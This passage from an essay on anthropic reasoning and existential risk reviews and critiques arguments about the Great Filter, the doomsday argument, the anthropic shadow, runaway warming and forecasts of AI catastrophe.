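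He puts that lifetime into the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilizations transmitting in our galaxy by multiplying the rate at which they arise by how long they last. With optimistic assumptions about life and intelligence, one arises every 100 years. This gives

N ≈ 0.01 × L

where L is the lifetime in years, so only one or two would be transmitting at any time. It is then no surprise that radio searches have found nothing.

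But this explains only the lack of radio signals, not the lack of colonization. If one civilization arose every 100 years, 10 million would have arisen in the last billion years, and any one of their AIs could have spread. Garrett writes that a civilization of machines would be especially well suited to exploring space. He takes the absence of large alien structures as further support for a filter, and suggests that the machines may die along with their makers. A nuclear war early in AI development could destroy both. It is much harder to see why a superintelligence that had deliberately killed its makers would also die in all 10 million cases.

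*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) replies similarly that once a civilization has advanced AI and industry that runs itself, it is hard to explain why it would not send out at least some quiet probes or archives. The paper also answers a 2026 proposal by Popov that AI advisers would make civilizations too rational to expand for prestige or romance. It accepts that prestige motivates much human exploration, but argues that what is rational depends on one's goals, and that some goals, such as safety or collecting resources, would favour expansion.

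Dougan (2026), in *The Great Filter hypothesis*, suggests instead that civilizations die out because contraception lets their populations shrink, and that their machines, which never become conscious, stop working once nobody is left to use them. This would explain why neither the makers nor the machines spread. However, a probe could copy itself without being conscious, as bacteria do. Turchin thinks a single self-copying probe with quite limited AI could be enough for machines to spread, so Dougan's proposal works only if no civilization ever builds one.

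### Objections to Grace's argument

Xu accepts for the sake of argument that SIA is right, but denies that it points to a late filter. A civilization that colonized galaxies could run computer simulations containing vast numbers of people who seem to live at our stage. Suppose there would be a trillion times as many of these simulated people per galaxy as there would be real people at our stage if the filter were late. SIA would then favour expansion with simulations over a late filter by a trillion to one. So anyone who would infer a late filter from SIA should instead conclude that we live in a simulation run by a civilization that got past the filter. Turchin agrees that abundant simulations could explain why we seem to live so early, but finds little comfort in this because he expects most simulations to be short.

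Stuart Armstrong at first found no flaw in Grace's argument, but later objected in *SIA won't doom you* that it leaves out time. Because we know roughly how old the galaxy is, SIA favours universes with many civilizations at our stage now. But the empty sky is only evidence about civilizations that have had time to spread. If all civilizations had reached our stage together, none would have had time to spread, and we wouldn't need a late filter to explain why we see nobody. Grace therefore needs an extra premise, that a universe with many civilizations now also had many civilizations a million years ago. This seems reasonable, since planets differ in age by billions of years.

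Armstrong later developed anthropic decision theory, which asks what an observer should do instead of what she should believe. Suppose the filter is equally likely to be early or late. If it is late, there are Ω civilizations at our stage, and each will die with probability p unless it pays a cost C for protection. Survival is worth B. A civilization that cares only about itself should pay if

C < Bp / 2

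Now suppose it cares equally about all civilizations and expects the others to make the same choice. If the filter is early, one civilization wastes C. If it is late, Ω civilizations each pay C and gain Bp on average. It should then pay if

C < Bp × Ω / (Ω + 1)

With a million civilizations, an altruist would act as if the late filter had a probability of 0.999999, which is Turchin's figure, even though the probability is still 50%. The difference comes from how much the decision affects. On this view, Grace's argument gives an altruist a reason to spend more on safety, but it doesn't make doom more likely.

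Turchin raises another problem himself. If the universe is so large that every possible observer exists, I was bound to exist somewhere, so my existence can't be evidence for a world with more observers. In *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia*, Turchin (2020) answers that SIA then turns into SSA. We can no longer use it to infer how many observers there are, but we can still infer that we are probably in a region with more observers like us.

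His example is panspermia, the spread of life between planets on pieces of rock. Life may be so unlikely to begin that it does so only once in a galaxy. If it can then travel between stars, it might reach 10 billion habitable planets; otherwise it stays on one. Even if only one in a million galaxies with life allowed panspermia, those galaxies would have 10,000 times as many planets with life as all the others. But if only one in a trillion allowed it, they would have about 1% of the total. Turchin thinks we are probably in a panspermia galaxy, but nobody knows what proportion of galaxies allow it.

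If he is right, the difficulty of starting life can't explain why our galaxy looks empty, and a late filter becomes more likely. He admits that other early filters would remain, such as asteroid impacts or the difficulty of evolving multicellular life. If SIA turns into SSA, it also no longer cancels Carter and Leslie's update, and Turchin accepts that the ordinary doomsday argument then holds.

### Choosing a future at random

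If a late filter has killed every civilization before us, it has presumably killed many that were careful. Turchin and Yampolskiy, in *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, compare this to a puzzle from decision theory. Death tells a man in Damascus that they will meet tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted his choice and will be waiting in whichever city he chooses. If he instead chooses with a random device that Death can't predict, he has a 50% chance of surviving. Likewise, if we are a typical civilization, our best plan is probably the one that killed the others. Turchin and Yampolskiy suggest using random choices to decide which technologies to develop and which to give up.

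The strategy can't work very well, or we would see the civilizations it had saved. If 100 civilizations reached our stage and the strategy saved one in ten, ten would still be around. So Turchin and Yampolskiy look for a strategy unusual enough that fewer than 100 civilizations would have been likely to try it. Seven coin flips have 128 outcomes. If only one leads to survival, our chance is 1 in 128, or just under 1%.

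The computer programmer Vladimir Slepnev first objected that randomness was unnecessary. He argued that if you know an equally clever student failed a guessing exam by giving the obvious answer, you should choose the next most obvious one. Turchin replied in the comments on his LessWrong post of the same title that a student knows how many went before her, but civilizations don't. If they all assumed that 100 others had come before them, they would all make the same unusual choice and die. Slepnev then agreed that randomizing could make sense.

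Randomizing could also become the filter itself. If every civilization reasons this way, nearly all of them abandon their best plan and die as a result. Turchin and Yampolskiy would therefore first flip another coin to decide whether to randomize at all, so about half of civilizations would keep their best plan. But if that plan is fatal, the extra coin halves the chance of survival to 1 in 256.

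They acknowledge that randomizing makes sense only if we are sure that other explanations of the empty sky are wrong. Suppose our best plan gives us a 50% chance if the filter is early and no chance if it is late, while seven coin flips give us 1 in 128 either way. Randomizing is then better only if we are more than 98% sure that the filter is late. Turchin's figure of 0.999999 is above that, but it depends on SIA and the rest of Grace's argument being correct. If we give the late filter even odds, as he roughly does for the doomsday argument as a whole, the best plan gives us a 25% chance and the coins give us less than 1%. In his draft, Turchin prefers to work on preventing the dangers that all civilizations might share, because that would help even if the doomsday argument is false.

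## Anthropic shadow and what past survival says about future risk

Turchin's third fact is that no past catastrophe has killed us. If one had, nobody would be here to find the traces. The survival of life on Earth for nearly 4 billion years is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that disasters capable of ending it are very rare. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people who rely on the historical record underestimate how often such disasters happen, a bias called the anthropic shadow.

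### The 2010 formula

Suppose that in some past period a supervolcano had a probability P of erupting, and that life had a probability Q of surviving an eruption. People who exist afterwards will find an eruption in their past with probability

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The numerator is the chance that an eruption happens and life survives it, and the denominator is the total chance that life survives. Ćirković and colleagues take P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 have no eruption, and life survives an eruption on another 50. So 50 of the 550 planets with survivors, or about 9%, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took 9% as the true probability would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as eruptions become deadlier, and if nobody ever survives one, survivors will find no eruptions in their past, however common eruptions are.

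In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) works out what this could mean for our future. He imagines a natural nuclear reactor in the Earth's core that may explode at any time and sterilize the surface. Its half-life is the time within which half of all Earth-like planets would have such an explosion.

| Half-life | Chance of lasting 4.5 billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 1 in 23 |
| 100 million years | 1 in 35 trillion |
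| 10 million years | about 1 in 10^135 |

The half-life in the last row is only 100 times shorter than in the first, although the luck required is vastly greater. So even if we have been extraordinarily lucky, we may have a long time left. Turchin estimates that, because of the anthropic shadow, natural extinction rates are 10 to 100 times higher than the record suggests, which still leaves us millions of years. If civilization-ending asteroid impacts happen every 3 million years instead of every 30 million, the risk per century is only about 0.003%.

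The physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom had already set a limit on how often universe-scale disasters happen, such as a collapse of the vacuum that would destroy everything it reached. If these were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, so they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such disasters happen at most once in a billion years. Turchin accepts this limit, but not for disasters confined to one planet, because we have no evidence that intelligence could have evolved on Earth any sooner.

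### Anthropic fragility

Millions of years would be enough time for us to settle other planets, so Turchin is more worried about catastrophes we might trigger ourselves. If a catastrophe is long overdue, a small disturbance could set it off, as a pin bursts an overinflated balloon. He calls this vulnerability anthropic fragility. It requires pressure that builds towards a threshold, and human actions that add to the pressure or disturb the system in a new way. We can't learn the threshold from history, because nobody survives crossing it. The idea doesn't apply to asteroids, since almost nothing we do makes an impact more likely.

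The reactor example doesn't support this step on its own, because if a catastrophe has a constant half-life, a planet that has survived 45 half-lives is in no more danger next year than a new one. Turchin turns to dangers that grow with age. He imagines a 90-year-old man, alone on an island, who doesn't know how long people live. If ages at death follow a normal distribution around 80, with a standard deviation of 10 years, the man has an even chance of living about 3.6 more years by Turchin's approximation. At 100, he would have an even chance of living about 2.4 more years.

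Those figures are 36% and 12% of the time since he turned 80. Turchin simplifies this to a rule that the remaining time under an anthropic shadow is about a tenth of the past time. He then assumes that the margin of safety shrinks by the same factor, so a man who could once jump safely from four metres might now die from a fall of 40 centimetres.

### Runaway global warming

Turchin's main example is a climate that tips into a "moist greenhouse", a second stable state that Popp and colleagues found in a 2016 simulation of a planet covered in water. The simulated planet averaged 57°C in this state, compared with about 15°C on Earth today, and Turchin assumes it would kill us all. He puts the moist greenhouse about 45°C above today's temperature, and the Earth has been 15°C warmer than now without tipping. Someone who trusted that record would therefore expect the tipping point to lie between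 15°C and 45°C of warming. Turchin divides these figures by ten and gets 1.5°C to 4.5°C, which we could reach this century.

He says only that the probability of this is small. The one figure he cites is the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 0.1% for existential risk from climate change this century. Yet Turchin concludes, without a number to support it, that fragility makes natural risks comparable to those from AI, nuclear war and synthetic biology over the next 100 years.

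Turchin argues on statistical grounds that past warm periods can't reassure us. About 55 million years ago, temperatures rose by around 8°C and later fell again. He suggests that this warming might have had a 99% chance of running away, and that we would still see only the history in which it didn't. If he is right, the tipping point could be lower than we would infer from the record, but that wouldn't justify dividing it by ten, a factor he derived for remaining time and then applied to temperature.

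A commenter on Turchin's Effective Altruism Forum post showed how much the estimated safety margin depends on the assumed chance of past survival. The commenter took 18°C as the most warming that life has survived. If the chance of surviving it was 1 in 1,000, the average margin left is 2.6°C, but if it was one half, the margin is 26°C. Turchin thought 1 in 1,000 was reasonable but admitted the figure was hard to estimate.

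On the climate science itself, Turchin cites estimates that runaway warming would require between about 3,400 and 30,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, while the worst official scenario he cites reaches about 1,000 by 2100. The commenter also pointed out that the planet modeled by Popp and colleagues starts 6°C warmer than the Earth. In another version of the same model, the Earth's climate becomes unstable somewhere between 16 and 32 times the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide. Assuming 2°C of warming per doubling, Turchin then put the tipping point at 9°C or 10°C above pre-industrial temperatures.

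That estimate comes from a physical model and involves no division by ten. Survival bias could distort only the parts of such a model that scientists fit to the past climate. Turchin also worries that carbon dioxide is now rising unusually fast and that the sea floor may hold more frozen methane than it did 55 million years ago. Both concerns are reasonable, but researchers can study them without anthropic reasoning.

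### How lucky can we have been?

The Fermi paradox gives us a limited reason to think we have been lucky. The observable universe has about 10^22 stars, so if fewer than one in 10^22 produces a civilization, we should expect an empty sky, and we need not suppose that the odds were far worse. If life is very unlikely to begin, that alone could explain the empty sky, leaving little for past catastrophes to explain.

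Turchin replies that Earth could be fragile even if its survival took only a few orders of magnitude of luck. In an appendix, he counts 10^20 stars close enough to matter and assumes that catastrophes account for half of the filtering in orders of magnitude, which gives a planet a 1 in 10^10 chance of surviving them. That chance corresponds to about 33 halvings in 4 billion years, or a half-life of 120 million years, but the equal split is a guess. In his main text, he argues that evolution has more time on a planet that stays habitable for longer, so selection should favour lucky escapes from catastrophe until a further escape would be as improbable as faster evolution. He leaves the details of this trade-off for further study and accepts that the two probabilities may differ by many orders of magnitude.

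### Does the shadow exist at all?

The philosopher Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the 2010 formula but denies that it makes the record misleading. The formula gives what survivors will see for a known P, whereas survivors know the record and have to infer P from it. They also know that life has survived, which is evidence that P is low.

Suppose Q is still 0.1 and survivors find one eruption in the past 11 periods. They compare the hypothesis that P is 1/11, the rate they observe, with the hypothesis that P is 1/2.

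| What the survivors learn | Which value of P it favours |
|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 periods | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| Given that, there was exactly one eruption | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

The shadow appears only if we use the second row without the first. The cancellation is exact because the chance of surviving k eruptions is Q^k, whatever the value of P. Once the survivors know how many eruptions there were, they learn nothing more about P from the fact that life survived them.

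Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the same record but would have existed whatever happened on Earth. She has no survival bias to correct, and Thomas sees no reason for an Earthling with the same evidence to reach a different estimate. *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar point using a planet where the colour of the sky stands in for survival. A blue sky makes the inhabitants' record misleading, but it is also more likely if catastrophes are rare, so they can ignore the colour.

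This reasoning doesn't depend on accepting SIA. Thomas relies on the more ordinary principle that we should match our expectations to known chances, though he expects some philosophers to dispute how he applies it. Jessica Taylor argues in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* that SSA doesn't support anthropic shadow either. For example, people were alive before the Cold War, so if it had been very likely to end in nuclear war, a random observer would probably have lived before it. Turchin himself reasons this way when he says that 75 years without a nuclear war are evidence against one typically happening within ten years.

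He resists extending this to older dangers because he counts as observers only people who can understand the anthropic shadow, and they have existed for about 50 years. But on Thomas's analysis, it doesn't matter when observers appeared. If the natural extinction rate were 7 in 100,000 per year, our species would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years. Our survival is therefore evidence against such a high rate, even if nobody was thinking about it for most of that time.

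Turchin's best reply is to an earlier objection from Armstrong, who used SIA to argue that we probably live on one of the safer planets. In Turchin's example, there are 10,000 dangerous planets, of which 1% survive, and ten perfectly safe ones. That leaves 100 dangerous planets and ten safe ones, so we are probably on a dangerous one. This is correct, but survival is still strong evidence of safety, because it cuts the ratio of dangerous to safe planets from 1,000:1 to 10:1. Turchin's conclusion depends on the assumption that most planets are dangerous, which has to be established from astronomy and geology.

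The anthropic shadow is more plausible if the universe is so large that someone survives somewhere whatever the rate of catastrophes, because our existence is then weaker evidence about that rate. *Against Anthropic Shadow* describes a failed attempt to rescue the shadow this way. Without the shadow, anthropic fragility is reduced to the sensible warning that a long record of safety may not apply to actions nobody has taken before.

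### Future survival and AI

None of this gives an estimate of the risk from AI, because the shadow is a correction to a historical record and there is no record of past AI catastrophes. Two posts apply similar reasoning to AI, but start from our future survival instead of our past survival.

Miller and Turchin begin with quantum immortality. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Some people infer that they will always experience survival, because there is always a branch in which they survive. Suppose you guess the tenth digit of pi before going to sleep, and seven quantum coins are then tossed. You will die in the night unless your guess is right or all seven coins land heads. Given that you survive, the probability that you guessed correctly is

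0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/128) ≈ 93%

If you are certain to survive, it seems you should already be 93% confident in your guess. But the digit is the same in every branch, so if you guessed wrong, you still survive in the branches where the coins all land heads. On that way of counting, your confidence should stay at 10%. Miller and Turchin compare a correct guess to pessimists about AI being wrong, and the coins all landing heads to a lucky escape.

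Turchin, who wrote most of the second half, suggests that the luck might already be visible, an effect he calls a "future anthropic shadow". If we are going to survive, we may find ourselves in a branch where something is about to slow AI down, such as a war over Taiwan that cuts off the supply of advanced chips. Besides quantum branching, he has to assume that our history is selected from many whole histories, and that those with more future observers are more likely to be ours. He concedes that "we haven't proved it yet", and that he doesn't know how the effect would reach back in time.

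That gap is hard to fill. Catastrophes that would have left no survivors are missing from our record because nobody would be here to read it. But if AI is going to kill everyone in some branches, the people in those branches are still alive today and reading the same news about Taiwan as everyone else. Quantum immortality would also mean only that you survive in some branch, even if civilization doesn't.

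In *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, the blogger Karlin uses the idea to make a forecast. He thinks that if advanced AI is close and very dangerous, we must take seriously the possibility of a catastrophe before the early 2030s that sets AI back without killing everyone. It would probably be a war between the United States and China, or a bioterrorist attack that turns the world against AI. He applies SSA to moments of experience and argues that most of them belong to histories in which civilization survives. This argument doesn't require quantum branching.

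But SSA also produces the doomsday argument, which supports the opposite conclusion. To reach his conclusion, Karlin must count the extra observers in favour of a long history and then ignore our early position in it. Turchin considers a rule of this kind as one way his own version might work. Karlin could answer that surviving civilizations will simulate their ancestors, making moments like ours common in their histories, but his forecast would then depend on those simulations.

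The length of the delay is another problem. Karlin guesses that a conventional war would set AI back by about five years. One commenter replied that this would add far too few observers to matter, and that the delay would have to last about 1,000 years. Karlin acknowledges that the whole theory may be false. He also gives reasons to fear a war that don't depend on an anthropic shadow, including China's military build-up and the race to develop AI. On historical grounds, he puts the chance of a war by 2050 between 10% and 50%.
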